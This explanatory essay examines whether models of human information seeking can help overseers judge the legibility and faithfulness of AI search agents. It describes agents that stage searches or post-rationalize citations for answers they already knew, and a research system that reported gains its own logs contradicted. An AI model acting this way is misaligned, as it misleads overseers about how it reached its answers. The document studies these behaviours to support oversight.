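# Judging whether AI search behavior is legible, using research on human information seeking

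## What would it mean for an AI's search to be legible?

Information seeking is trying to find something out, whether by asking a colleague, browsing a library or using a search engine. Information scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied it for decades, and their models describe how people follow cues, give up on a source, rewrite a query and stop. Language models now do much of the same work. A *search agent* is a language model that repeatedly issues queries, reads the results and decides its next step until it answers. An *overseer*, which can be a person or a monitoring system, then has to judge whether the search was sensible and whether it really produced the answer, usually with only a record of the search as evidence.

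### One search, step by step

Take an invented but ordinary case. A user asks for the birthplace of the director of the film in which Heath Ledger played the Joker. The agent

1. writes a line of reasoning (it needs the film first), sends the query "Heath Ledger Joker film", and opens the encyclopedia article on Ledger, which names *The Dark Knight*;
2. sends "The Dark Knight 2008 director" and reads Christopher Nolan's name in the list of results, without opening anything;
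3. sends "Christopher Nolan birthplace", opens a biography and finds London;
4. answers "London" and cites the biography.

The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the agent's queries, results, pages opened, any visible reasoning, and the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of an agent that searches Wikipedia, treats one turn of the search loop as a step from one internal state of the model to the next. Between the two states are the agent's written reasoning, the context window (all the text from earlier steps that the model can still draw on), the query, and the evidence returned. A record can include all of these, but it can't include the internal state that the answer comes from.

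In that study, the search tool returned 50 paragraphs per query but only the top 10 entered the agent's context, so a log of the tool's results would include paragraphs the agent never read. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, collected trajectories by intercepting each call to the search tool. They stored the query, the ranked list of documents and the reasoning text for every turn, along with the final answer for each trajectory. They had to leave out commercial agents, which don't expose the intermediate data.

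Deployed agents run the loop in different ways. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Claude sent one query at a time, while the other three often sent several at once. The loop starts with the decision whether to search at all, and models differ a lot there too. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Trajectories can also be longer than the Joker example. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, models averaged about 18 to 36 rounds per trajectory and opened 8 to 18 distinct pages.

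### Four properties that come apart

People who want to trust a search tend to want four things from it, and they can easily take one as a sign of the others.

- A search is *human-like* if it stays close to a human baseline, meaning a measured or modeled pattern of how people search.
- A trajectory is *legible* if an overseer can correctly work out from it what the agent did and why.
- A trajectory is *faithful* if the displayed steps are the ones that actually produced the answer.
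- A search is *auditable* if its record is complete and reliable enough for someone to check it afterwards.

The word "correctly" matters in the definition of legible because a trajectory can be easy to read, with no step missing, and still lead its reader to the wrong conclusion about where the answer came from. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses "legibility" in a weaker sense, to mean whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning. Reasoning that is confused or has no bearing on the final answer can still get full marks. The paper also scores *coverage*, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Both scores are useful, and the five models tested in 2025 got above 95 percent on each, but high scores don't rule out a reader being misled about the answer's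 source.

Suppose that in the Joker example the agent could already answer "London" before it sent the first query, as any current model could, and it ran the three queries anyway. The trajectory could match the one above word for word. It would be human-like, but an overseer would wrongly conclude that the search produced the answer, and couldn't check if the log kept the queries but not the pages. Models can answer some search-benchmark questions without searching. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gave 3,869 of these questions to a DeepSeek model with no search tool, and it answered 37 percent correctly from *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model learned in training. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 19 percent correctly. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls the citation version of this behavior *post-rationalization*, in which the model produces an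 answer first and then looks for support in the retrieved documents.

Suppose instead that the agent sends twenty queries in one batch, mostly strings of names and dates, writes no reasoning, and takes its answer, London, from a snippet in the fourteenth list of results. This search is fully faithful, because the agent would have answered differently without that snippet, but no person would search that way. If half of the results were missing from the log, no overseer could reconstruct or check the search either.

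A search can be legible even when it is unfaithful and hardly human-like. Suppose an agent looking for Nolan's birthplace sends the same clumsy query eight times, gets back only plot summaries of Batman cartoons, and then answers "London", citing one of them. An overseer will work out that the agent remembered the answer and attached a source to it. But if the log kept only snippets, nobody could rule out that the cited page mentioned Nolan's birthplace further down. Such gaps are common. The trajectories in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) were good enough for counting events but not for full reconstruction, because the saved records left out some search results and kept only excerpts of others.

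The remaining case is an auditable search with none of the other properties. Suppose an AI runs nearly two hundred queries that keep returning to earlier ones, answers from memory, and leaves a complete log, including a copy of each page. Nobody could understand the search by reading the log. But someone could test whether the answer depended on the pages by replaying the run with Nolan's birthplace removed from all of them, and would see that the answer stays the same.

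This last search would not be auditable under the definition in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which requires that independent reviewers be able to verify an agent's claims with far less effort than it took to generate them ($E_{\text{verify}} \ll E_{\text{generate}}$). A system fails if reviewers have to re-run the work or piece the reasoning together from logs. This requirement is reasonable, because people will rarely do a check that takes as much effort as the original research. But the definition makes legibility part of auditability, so it doesn't separate the problem of an incomplete log from that of a complete log the overseer can't understand. More logging only helps with the first problem.

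### Odd is not the same as unfaithful

A search is *odd* if it is unlike some reference pattern, and *unfaithful* if the displayed steps didn't produce the answer. An overseer can measure oddness directly by comparing the search trajectory with the reference, but has to infer unfaithfulness.

Robotics researchers ran into part of this distinction earlier. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a manager watching an office robot that can only move down, left and right. The manager thinks the robot is either fetching coffee or delivering mail. The robot takes an unexpected path, after which it can no longer reach the mail. If coffee and mail really are the only options, this path reveals the robot's goal very clearly (they call that legibility) while being a path the manager would not have predicted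 (so it scores low on what they call *explicability*). To put the two on one scale, they treat the observer as a Bayesian with several candidate models $\mathcal{M}$ of the robot, plus a catch-all $\mathcal{M}^0$ that stands for "something I haven't thought of" and gives every possible behavior the same small probability. The explicability of an observed behavior $\tau$ is then

$$\mathcal{E}(\tau) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{M} \neq \mathcal{M}^0} P(\mathcal{M} \mid \tau)$$

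In these terms, behavior is odder the more it shifts the observer's belief toward $\mathcal{M}^0$. For a search agent, the patterns known from human search could serve as the candidate models. Oddness therefore depends on which models the observer has. A batch of twenty simultaneous queries will baffle an overseer who has only seen people search, but not one who has read a thousand agent logs. The formula also doesn't measure faithfulness. The robot gets the coffee by going to the coffee machine, but a search agent can carry out a whole search even if it had the answer from the start.

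Some kinds of oddness take only a few lines of code to count. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) counts answers given without any search, repeated identical queries, and malformed or empty queries, and finds lower accuracy in trajectories that contain them, so oddness can be a sign of failure. Long searches can be too. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on the same 830 questions. When some agents got a question right and others got it wrong, the correct ones had made 14 fewer search calls on average. The paper suggests that agents search for a long time because they are failing, at least as much as they fail because they search for a long time. Such a search is odd, but it may well be entirely faithful, because the trajectory accurately records that the agent is lost.

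Even the link between search behavior and failure doesn't always appear. *LongSearchEval* correlated eleven recorded behaviors with its outcome scores over 1,600 trajectories, and the largest correlation was 0.14. Neither study measured faithfulness.

To get evidence about faithfulness, researchers usually have to change something and run the agent again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and had it answer with citations. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. When asked who played the Joker, the model first cited the article on Heath Ledger. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. On three Wikipedia-based datasets, the citation moved in this way for between 9 and 15 percent of the baseline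 model's cited claims (3 percent on a dataset of web text). When the researchers removed the four words, the citations returned to the original passages. A citation that moves this easily was probably never a good guide to where the answer came from, though the test only shows how the model picks a citation after tampering, not which passage it used the first time. The original answer and citation were both correct, so reading the first trajectory would not have revealed the problem.

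### What an overseer can judge at each level of access

How much of this an overseer can even attempt depends on how much of the trajectory is available.

An overseer who sees only the final report and its citations can check that each cited page exists and supports the sentence attached to it. This catches invented and misread sources, but the overseer still can't tell which pages the agent used, or what it read and left out. Amani and colleagues broke answers down into single claims and found that between 14 and 53 percent of claims, depending on the platform and setting, had support in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. Upwards of 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything the search returned, and an overseer can't distinguish these from the first group using the report alone.

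**Queries and results.** An overseer who can see the agent's actions can tell the two groups apart, count queries and repeats, and check whether the needed evidence ever turned up. The overseer can also compare the whole sequence with a human baseline, since research on human search has long used query logs of this kind. Checking whether the evidence turned up is often the most informative of these. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reports 366 questions on which some agents retrieved the key evidence and others didn't. The agents that retrieved it answered correctly 74 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent, so agents evidently could rarely answer those questions from memory. On the benchmark questions that DeepSeek could answer unaided 37 percent of the time, an overseer could infer much less about the search from a correct answer.

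At this level, we still cannot see why the system did what it did. Rasheed and colleagues discuss the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana, which reported an improvement in training efficiency although its own experiments had used 23 percent more computation. The logs recorded what the system ran and the results, but evaluators still spent hours trying to reconstruct how it had got from those results to that claim.

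**Queries, results and visible reasoning.** Researchers who study human search logs never had this level of access. *AgentIR* (2026) points out that research agents write out the reasoning behind each query, which human users of a search engine don't do. An overseer can therefore check one step against the next. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu et al., 2025) defines three such checks: whether the query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning takes account of the results just returned, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer. A second model judged an agent called Search-R1 on questions that need several documents. The queries followed from the reasoning 82 percent of the time, but the reasoning took account of the results only 56 percent of the time. One question concerned the husband of a Louisa Goldman. The search returned a biography of a banker "born … to Samuel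 Sachs and Louisa Goldman", but the agent wrote that there was no information about her husband.

Other work agrees that reasoning adds a lot. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a search went wrong, uses only models with exposed reasoning, on the grounds that fine-grained auditing needs it. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only a model's actions did much worse than monitors that also saw its reasoning. (The tasks there were not searches and one of the main models was very small, so this is only suggestive.)

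But these checks test whether pieces of text fit together. The staged search for Nolan's birthplace would pass all three of Xu and colleagues' tests. Emmons and colleagues accept that faithfulness can't be measured directly, so they score only problems hard enough that a model has to reason in writing to solve them. On easier problems, the written reasoning may be a rationalization added afterwards. By a similar argument, displayed search steps should deserve more trust when the model could not have known the answer beforehand.

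### The proposal under test

Reading long trajectories is slow, and rerunning agents under altered conditions is expensive. Research on human search could help an overseer choose which steps to examine. Models of *information scent* describe how searchers use cues such as link text to estimate what lies behind a link. Models of *patch leaving* describe how they decide to stop working through one source and go to another. Other research measures how people change their queries. An overseer could use this work to predict what an agent will do next from its queries and results, without any visible reasoning, and flag the steps that depart from the predictions.

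The proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that agents have constraints and aims comparable to people's, since otherwise differences in how they search would reflect only their different situations. There are already reasons to doubt this. Reading an extra page takes a person time and patience, while it takes an agent computation and space in its context window. Pezzuti and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people typically give up after two or three reformulations, but one of the agents they recorded went on for 186 turns. People also often pursue several tasks in one session, whereas an agent's run serves a single question. There are few direct comparisons, and those that exist are often tied to one task or rely on simulation, according to *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026).

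The other assumption is that departure from the human pattern goes with unfaithfulness. For oddness to be worth flagging, it has to be the case that

$$P(\text{odd} \mid \text{unfaithful}) > P(\text{odd} \mid \text{faithful})$$

and the bigger the gap, the more useful the flag. This could hold. An agent that isn't using its results has no particular reason to follow the best-looking link, or to leave a page when the page runs dry. But it could also fail, and in an awkward direction. An agent that has the answer from the start runs into no dead ends, so its search may come out shorter and tidier than a faithful one. If staged searches mostly look like that, the inequality runs the other way, and an overseer who follows the baseline will spend the day reading the trajectories of agents that were really searching.

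## How do people choose which link to follow, and do agents choose the same way?

To judge whether an agent's choice of page is odd, an overseer needs to predict which page a searcher would normally open. The most developed source of such predictions is *information foraging theory*, which treats a person looking for information the way ecologists treat an animal looking for food. Pirolli and Card proposed it in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995). Later work turned it into a formula that uses a link's words to estimate the probability that a person will click it. The formula predicts people's clicks fairly well, but there is much less evidence about agents, many of which never click links.

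### A theory borrowed from ecology

An animal spends time looking for food and more time catching and eating it. Optimal foraging theory, in biology, asks which ways of feeding bring in the most energy for that time. Pirolli and Card swapped energy for information, so that the rate a searcher would want to maximize is

$$R = \frac{V}{T_s + T_h}$$

where $V$ is the value of the information gained, $T_s$ is the time spent searching, and $T_h$ is the time spent handling what turns up, for instance by reading it. They applied this to Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorts a huge document collection into about ten clusters and shows a few typical words and titles for each. Value was simply the number of relevant documents a person collected. The time costs came from videotapes of four people, two of whom were Pirolli and Card themselves.

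The equation implies that a searcher should rank items by profitability, meaning expected gain divided by handling time, and work down the ranking as long as the next item's profitability is at least the average rate of gain from the items above it. The searcher should ignore everything below that cutoff, however often it turns up. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail. If there are better things to read, getting more junk mail is no reason to start reading it.

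On this account, a page has value only relative to a task. A biography of Christopher Nolan is very useful to someone who wants his birthplace and of little use to someone shopping for Batman toys. So an overseer can't judge whether an agent opened a sensible page without knowing what the agent was looking for at that step.

Pirolli and Card didn't assume that people do this arithmetic or have perfect information. They expected people to *satisfice*, or take an option that is good enough. The bigger obstacle is that nobody can see the value of a page before opening it. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, therefore added models of information scent to their models of which items to pursue and how long to stay in a patch. Information scent is the searcher's estimate of what a link leads to.

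### From words to scent to clicks

The formula rests on an idea from memory research called *spreading activation*. Attending to one concept activates others that a person associates with it, so reading "patient" on a link brings "medical" to mind. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, write the activation of a goal word $i$, when the searcher looks at a link $L$, as

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_{j \in L} W_j S_{ji}$$

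and the scent of the link, for a goal $G$, as the sum over all the goal's words:

$$IS(G, L) = \sum_{i \in G} A_i$$

$B_i$ is how active the goal word is before the person looks at the link. It is the same for every link on the page, so Fu and Pirolli set it to zero. $S_{ji}$ is the strength of association between link word $j$ and goal word $i$. It is very close to what linguists call pointwise mutual information:

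$$S_{ji} \approx \log \frac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

This is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Fu and Pirolli estimated it from large text collections and, for rare words, from web queries. They didn't need to observe a searcher to get these numbers, which is convenient for an overseer.

$W_j$ is the attention the searcher gives to link word $j$. It shrinks exponentially as the number of words grows, and with Fu and Pirolli's settings, each word after about the twentieth adds less than 1 percent to the total. This seems right for a person skimming a page, but it's a stranger assumption for a language model, which takes in the whole snippet.

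To get from scent to behavior, the model needs a choice rule. The probability of clicking link $n$ out of the set $C$ of links on the page is

$$P(n \mid C) = \frac{e^{IS(n)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{IS(j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. When $\tau$ is small, the searcher nearly always takes the link with the most scent. Fu and Pirolli used $\tau = 1$.

Suppose a person is on a fan site about Christopher Nolan and wants to know where Nolan was born. The goal words are "Nolan" and "birthplace", and the page has three links. The table gives invented figures for how many times more often than chance each link word occurs near each goal word. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume every link word gets full attention ($W_j = 1$).

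| Link | Near "Nolan" | Near "birthplace" | Scent | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early life | early 1, life 1 | early 4, life 5 | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | 80% |
| Film awards | film 8, awards 2 | film ½, awards ½ | ln 4 ≈ 1.4 | 16% |
| Batman toys | Batman 10, toys 1 | Batman ½, toys ⅕ | ln 1 = 0 | 4% |

For "Early life", the scent is ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 4 + ln 5, which is ln 20. The exponential in the choice rule undoes the logarithm, so the three links' chances of being chosen are in the ratio 20 : 4 : 1. "Early life" is five times as likely to be chosen as the next link, although it shares no word with the goal.

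A link's chance of being clicked also depends on the other links available. If the site had no "Early life" link, "Film awards" would have the same scent as before, but its chance of a click would rise from 16 to 80 percent. An overseer therefore can't tell whether a choice was odd from the opened page alone, and the log has to include the links the agent passed over.

### How well scent predicts people's clicks

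Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, tested an early version on eight Scatter/Gather users, who chose clusters 151 times. He scored the clusters by spreading activation, by a related measure of word similarity, and by counting the words that a cluster's summary shared with the task description. All three predicted the choices much better than chance. The word count did surprisingly well for the clusters it ranked highly, but it couldn't rank the 56 percent of clusters that shared no word with the task.

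SNIF-ACT is a program that simulates a person browsing the web. Fu and Pirolli compared its first version with four people on two tasks, finding a shop that sold a particular set of posters for the film *Antz* and finding out when a comedy troupe would play at a university. The four people clicked 91 links. For each click, the program ranked all the links on the page by scent. People had chosen the top-ranked link 19 times and the second-ranked link 15 times. Ranking links by their position on the page predicted people's choices less well, since they chose the first link on the page only twice and the second three times.

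Scent matters, but in 72 of the 91 cases people chose a link other than the one with the strongest scent. An overseer who flagged every such choice would flag about four in five of these ordinary human choices.

Many of the misses turned out to have a common cause. In a second and larger test, Fu and Pirolli found that the links people favored and the program overlooked mostly came early on the page, while the ones it wrongly favored had high scent but were mostly near the bottom. People were satisficing. The second version of SNIF-ACT therefore reads links one at a time, and after each one it weighs reading on against clicking the best link so far. If $N$ is the number of links read, it updates the utilities of these two actions as follows:

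$$U_{\text{read on}} \leftarrow \frac{U_{\text{read on}} + IS(\text{current link})}{1 + N} \qquad U_{\text{click}} \leftarrow \frac{U_{\text{click}} + IS(\text{best link so far})}{1 + k + N}$$

With $k = 5$, clicking starts out unattractive. But the utility of reading on drops faster, particularly if the links are getting worse. In Fu and Pirolli's illustration, scent falls steadily from 10 to 2 over the first five links, and after four links the simulated person is more likely to click the best one than to read another. (Going back a page is a third option that competes with these two.)

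The larger test used 590 sessions from 74 people, who had eight tasks on either Yahoo's help pages or the research center's intranet. Fu and Pirolli counted how often people clicked each link, then ran the program the same number of times and counted its clicks. The table gives the share of the variation in people's counts that each model accounts for ($R^2$).

| Model | Yahoo help pages | Intranet |
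|---|---|---|
| SNIF-ACT 2.0: scent, with links read in order | .91 | .69 |
| SNIF-ACT 1.0: scent only | .62 | .35 |
| Position model: the chance of clicking depends only on how far down the page the reader is | .45 | .03 |

These numbers are impressive for a model of something as messy as browsing, but the study's design helped. Fu and Pirolli left out the 30 percent of pages with the fewest visits. They also put the model back on the person's path whenever it chose differently, so its mistakes couldn't pile up. And people were told not to use the sites' search boxes, which made their task very different from a search agent's. Most importantly, an $R^2$ of .91 means that the model can pick out the links that many people will click, whereas an overseer has only one trajectory from one searcher.

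Fu and Pirolli also ran the programs without returning them to a participant's path. On four of the intranet tasks, neither the participants nor SNIF-ACT 2.0 ever found the target page. The scent-only version found it in 7 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the task, presumably because it considered the links at the bottom of the page. An agent that reads a whole page before choosing would resemble the scent-only version, which is a worse model of people but did better on these four tasks. An overseer who compares such an agent with the human baseline could therefore flag it for being thorough.

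### What changes when the searcher is an agent

Many agents have no links to choose between. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how agents favor some sources over others, the agent gets the title, snippet and web address of up to ten results and can't open any of them. It uses the snippet as evidence, not as a clue to what the page contains. Other agents, such as the Wikipedia agent in *Bridge Evidence*, get whole paragraphs straight from the search tool. Both kinds of agent still choose their queries, but the scent formula predicts clicks, and they don't make any.

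*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that an agent doesn't run out of patience, so it can read all hundred results of a query. The paper also cites a question-answering experiment in which passages that looked highly relevant but lacked the answer made a model less accurate, while adding random passages improved accuracy by up to 35 percent in some configurations. A human reader would be unlikely to show either effect. If the result holds for search agents, following a strong scent to a page without the answer could reduce an agent's accuracy more than reading an irrelevant page.

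Some agents do choose which documents to open. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether the order of search results affects the answers of ten recent models. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. A search returned nine-word snippets of three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. The agent had three tool calls in total for searching and opening documents. Xiao and Yu then swapped the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers. Nine models gave the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses were missing to judge the tenth. When the models got all the evidence in full, without searching, order had no detectable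 effect on nine of the ten.

That looks a lot like the human habit of settling for an early link, and for one model it may be. Claude Opus 5 left the correct document unopened in 142 of the 200 trials that had the wrong document first, and gave the wrong answer in 43 percent of those. In the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, it never gave the wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of them, so its problem was how it used the evidence after choosing a link, which a theory of link choice doesn't explain.

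It is unclear whether agents generally favor early items as people do. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) found that agents browsing web pages were less likely to click an item when it was moved down the page, and more likely to click it when it was larger or had a high-contrast background. They also relied heavily on the item's text, which is compatible with following information scent. But in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), where people and models chose from randomly ordered lists, most models had little position bias, and people had more. The setups are too different to say which result applies to a list of search results.

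Agents can also choose links based on a guess from memory instead of the cues on the page. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of searches for scientific information, reports that human experts typically narrow a search with filters and explicit names, while agents often guess a candidate and then check it. An agent that has guessed "Nolan" will look for pages about Nolan before any result has mentioned him. Its choices may still follow scent, but for a goal it supplied from memory, which an overseer who has only the user's question doesn't know about.

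A person who asks an AI a question may not see any links. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024) compares someone who learns about mutual funds by browsing the web with someone who asks ChatGPT. The web user moves between separate pages and can see what else is on offer. The chatbot user has one conversation that grows with every answer and has no obvious boundaries, so it is hard to say what would count as a patch. The chatbot user also can't see which sources went unread or what they might have offered. These are hypotheses about people, not agents, and they come from a thought experiment informed by early observations from a lab study. The paper also cites earlier research that found no scent-following among people who browse with screen readers, which read pages aloud. If people stop following scent when a page reaches them in another form, there's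 little reason to assume that a model receiving pages as text will follow it.

### A training reward based on the theory

Developers can also build foraging theory into an agent on purpose. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, trained a search agent called InForage by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many searches and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward for one search is

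$$R = \beta^{\max(0,\, T-2)} \left( R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{gain}} \right)$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ scores the final answer, and $R_{\text{gain}}$ is the share of the needed documents that the agent retrieved, so the agent gets some credit for finding the right documents even if it answers wrongly. $T$ is the number of steps. Since $\beta$ is below 1, every step beyond the minimum of one search and one answer shrinks the whole reward. This is a version of weighing value against effort.

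Averaged over eight sets of questions, InForage answered 41.0 percent correctly, compared with 35.6 percent for the best competing method, Search-R1, built on the same small model. Removing the reward for retrieved documents lowered accuracy across the datasets. Removing the penalty for extra steps also lowered it, except on the complex web questions in Qian and Liu's own dataset, which may require longer searches.

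None of this shows that InForage forages like a person. Qian and Liu compared its answers with those of other systems but didn't compare its choices with people's clicks. People did the browsing for only 500 of the training examples, and GPT-4o then generated 20,000 more on its own. Qian and Liu also use "scent" differently from Pirolli and Card, for whom a searcher picks up scent from cues in the environment. In InForage, the word refers to the reasoning and queries that the model itself produces. InForage also has no step where it sees several links, estimates what is behind each and opens one.

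The reward doesn't favor faithful searches either. The three-query search for Nolan's birthplace from the Joker question takes four steps, including the answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.9$, for example, an agent that finds all the needed documents and answers correctly earns $0.81 \times 1.2 \approx 0.97$. If it instead runs one useless search and answers "London" from memory, it earns 1. A larger $\alpha$ would reverse that order, but at any setting, an agent that already knew the answer and ran the three queries anyway would earn exactly as much as one that needed them.

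### People and an agent in the same app

The most direct comparison comes from the music service Spotify. In *Same Outcomes, Different Journeys*, Movin, Hauff and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten multi-step tasks to 39 people and to a GPT-5 agent that operated the app through its screen. One task was to play the first track of the newest album by the composer for a Netflix series in which chess features heavily. Participants used their own phones and accounts, and each did about four tasks whose answers they didn't already know. The agent did each task five times, under different accounts. Movin and colleagues excluded 11 of its 50 runs, mostly because it had drawn on prior knowledge.

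The agent succeeded about as often as the participants did, in 56.4 percent of its runs compared with 53.3 percent of their attempts. Their queries were also similar. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the agent's first query had an average similarity of 0.58 to a participant's, compared with 0.57 between two participants' first queries. The agent was more consistent than people were, with a similarity of 0.75 between its own runs. The agent and the participants differed most on the chess task, where the agent searched for things like "chess netflix" and some participants typed "queen's gambit". The participants could use what they knew about television, but the agent was instructed not to.

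After the first query, the agent and the participants took different paths. From the search screen, the agent's next move led back to search 48 percent of the time. From a podcast's page, the agent returned to search 76 percent of the time, while participants did so 27 percent of the time and usually went on to an episode. From a playlist, the agent went to an artist's page 83 percent of the time, while participants went to the player half the time and to an artist's page about a third of the time. The agent also took fewer actions, with a median of 11 compared with the participants' 18. Still, when Movin and colleagues pooled all the tasks, about seven of the ten most frequent transitions were the same for both.

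An overseer who looked only at success and first queries would have wrongly concluded that this agent searched like a human. It's less clear why it searched differently. The agent was told to find out who wrote a song by first searching for that song, and that if information wasn't visible, "your only option is to search for and navigate to that information". It may have returned to search partly because it was following these instructions. The study also covers only one app and one agent, whose model dates from August 2025, and the participants were acquaintances of the researchers, mostly in Sweden and mostly long-time users of the app. Movin and colleagues didn't compute scent, so we can't tell from their results whether the agent followed weaker cues than people did or just had fewer reasons to browse.

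### What a scent score could flag

An overseer could still apply the formula wherever an agent saw a list of results and opened one. The overseer would infer the step's goal from the query or the visible reasoning, score every title and snippet against it, and calculate how likely the agent's choice was. A low-scent choice with no stated reason would be worth checking. If the results for "Christopher Nolan birthplace" include a biography and the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the agent opens the plot summary without comment, the choice needs explaining. It needs less explaining if the agent wrote that the biography was behind a paywall and the log confirms this.

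The threshold would have to be low, because people often pass over the link with the strongest scent. It would also have to be based on agents' own trajectories, because Fu and Pirolli chose their settings for people skimming web pages. An overseer could use a language model to judge relevance instead of counting which words occur together. This would probably give better scores, but the $R^2$ values above would no longer be evidence for the method. Even without scores, the theory provides terms for describing what happens in logs. *Beyond the Click* (2026) turned scent and patches into six labels for annotating the actions of human searchers.

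A scent score would miss the failures in Xiao and Yu's experiment because scent measures whether a page seems relevant, not whether it is true. The right and wrong documents answered the same question with different names, so their snippets would score about equally well. The score would also miss most staged searches. An agent that already knows Nolan was born in London and wants a page to cite will open the biography, just as an agent that doesn't know would.

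Scent might catch one kind of staged search. The overseer could score each choice twice, once against the goal words alone and once with the agent's eventual answer added. Suppose the agent passes over "Early life" and opens "Film schools in London" before any page or snippet has mentioned London. That choice would get a low first score and a high second one, which suggests that the agent already had London in mind. Fu and Pirolli's results don't show whether this would work in practice, and an agent that stuck to the obvious links would go undetected.

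## When do people leave a source or stop searching, and when do agents?

A searcher who has opened a page or a list of results must decide how long to stay with it. Foraging theory has an exact answer, the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. It implies that the right moment to leave depends on how long it takes to reach the next source, so a person and an agent reading the same material should often leave at different times. People follow the theorem only loosely. Few studies have tested agents directly, but the results suggest that agents search for too long more often than they leave too early.

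### The marginal value theorem

A bird on a berry bush eats more slowly as the easy berries run out, but it can't eat while flying to another bush. It wastes time flying if it leaves each bush too early, and picking over bare branches if it leaves too late. A person reading web pages about Christopher Nolan has the same problem, because they find fewer new facts the longer they stay on a page, and moving to another page takes time.

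Let $g(t)$ be the total gain after $t$ minutes in a patch, and $T$ the time it takes to reach the next one. If all patches are alike, the long-run rate of gain is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T + t}$$

The best $t$ is the one at which the derivative of $R$ is zero:

$$R'(t) = \frac{g'(t)(T+t) - g(t)}{(T+t)^2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}$$

The left side of the last equation is the searcher's current gain per minute, and the right side is the average gain per minute, including travel time. So the searcher should leave when the current rate falls to the average. If gains keep slowing down, staying raises the average before that point and lowers it afterwards.

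Suppose a page holds ten useful facts and a reader picks them up according to $g(t) = 10(1 - e^{-t/2})$. The current rate is then $5e^{-t/2}$, and the condition for leaving becomes

$$T = 2\left(e^{t/2} - 1\right) - t$$

| | Next page takes 1 minute to reach | Next page takes 0.1 minutes to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to leave | 1.7 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Facts collected from the page | 5.8 | 2.6 |
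| Facts per minute, including travel | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The faster-moving searcher leaves about three quarters of the page's facts behind and still learns more per minute. If an agent can move between sources quickly, the theorem implies that it should leave each one early, so an overseer shouldn't treat haste alone as odd. But cutting the travel time $T$ to a tenth cuts the stay $t$ only to about a third, because $T$ is roughly $t^2/4$ for short stays.

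If pages differ in quality, as real ones do, the searcher should leave each page when its current rate of new facts falls to the average for the whole environment. If that average is 2.1 facts per minute, the searcher should spend only about 20 seconds on an unusually poor page with five facts instead of ten. The ideal searcher therefore spends different amounts of time on different pages but always leaves when the rate has fallen to the same level. An overseer could check an agent's behavior against this rule without knowing how long a person would have stayed.

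The marginal value theorem is harder to apply to an agent than to a bird. An agent usually receives a page all at once, so its rate of gain doesn't fall within the page. The theorem fits a list of results better, or a line of inquiry that takes several queries. It also assumes that gains add up, whereas someone who wants Nolan's birthplace gains almost nothing until "London" turns up and nothing afterwards. And it only covers when to move to the next patch, not when to stop searching altogether.

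### What a query costs

Economic models of search, which the computer scientist Leif Azzopardi did much to develop, put a price on each action. In a simple version, a searcher issues $Q$ queries and reads $A$ documents for each. The gain is proportional to $Q^\alpha A^\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1 because each extra query or document adds less than the one before. The cost is $Q(c_q + c_a A)$, where $c_q$ is the cost of a query and $c_a$ the cost of reading a document. If depth runs into diminishing returns faster than new queries do ($\alpha > \beta$), the cheapest way to reach any given gain is to read

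$$A^* = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - \beta} \cdot \frac{c_q}{c_a}$$

documents per query. This gives the same advice as Charnov's theorem, since the more it costs to start a new list, the longer the searcher should stay with the current one. It also suggests when to stop altogether, namely when another query would cost more than its expected gain is worth.

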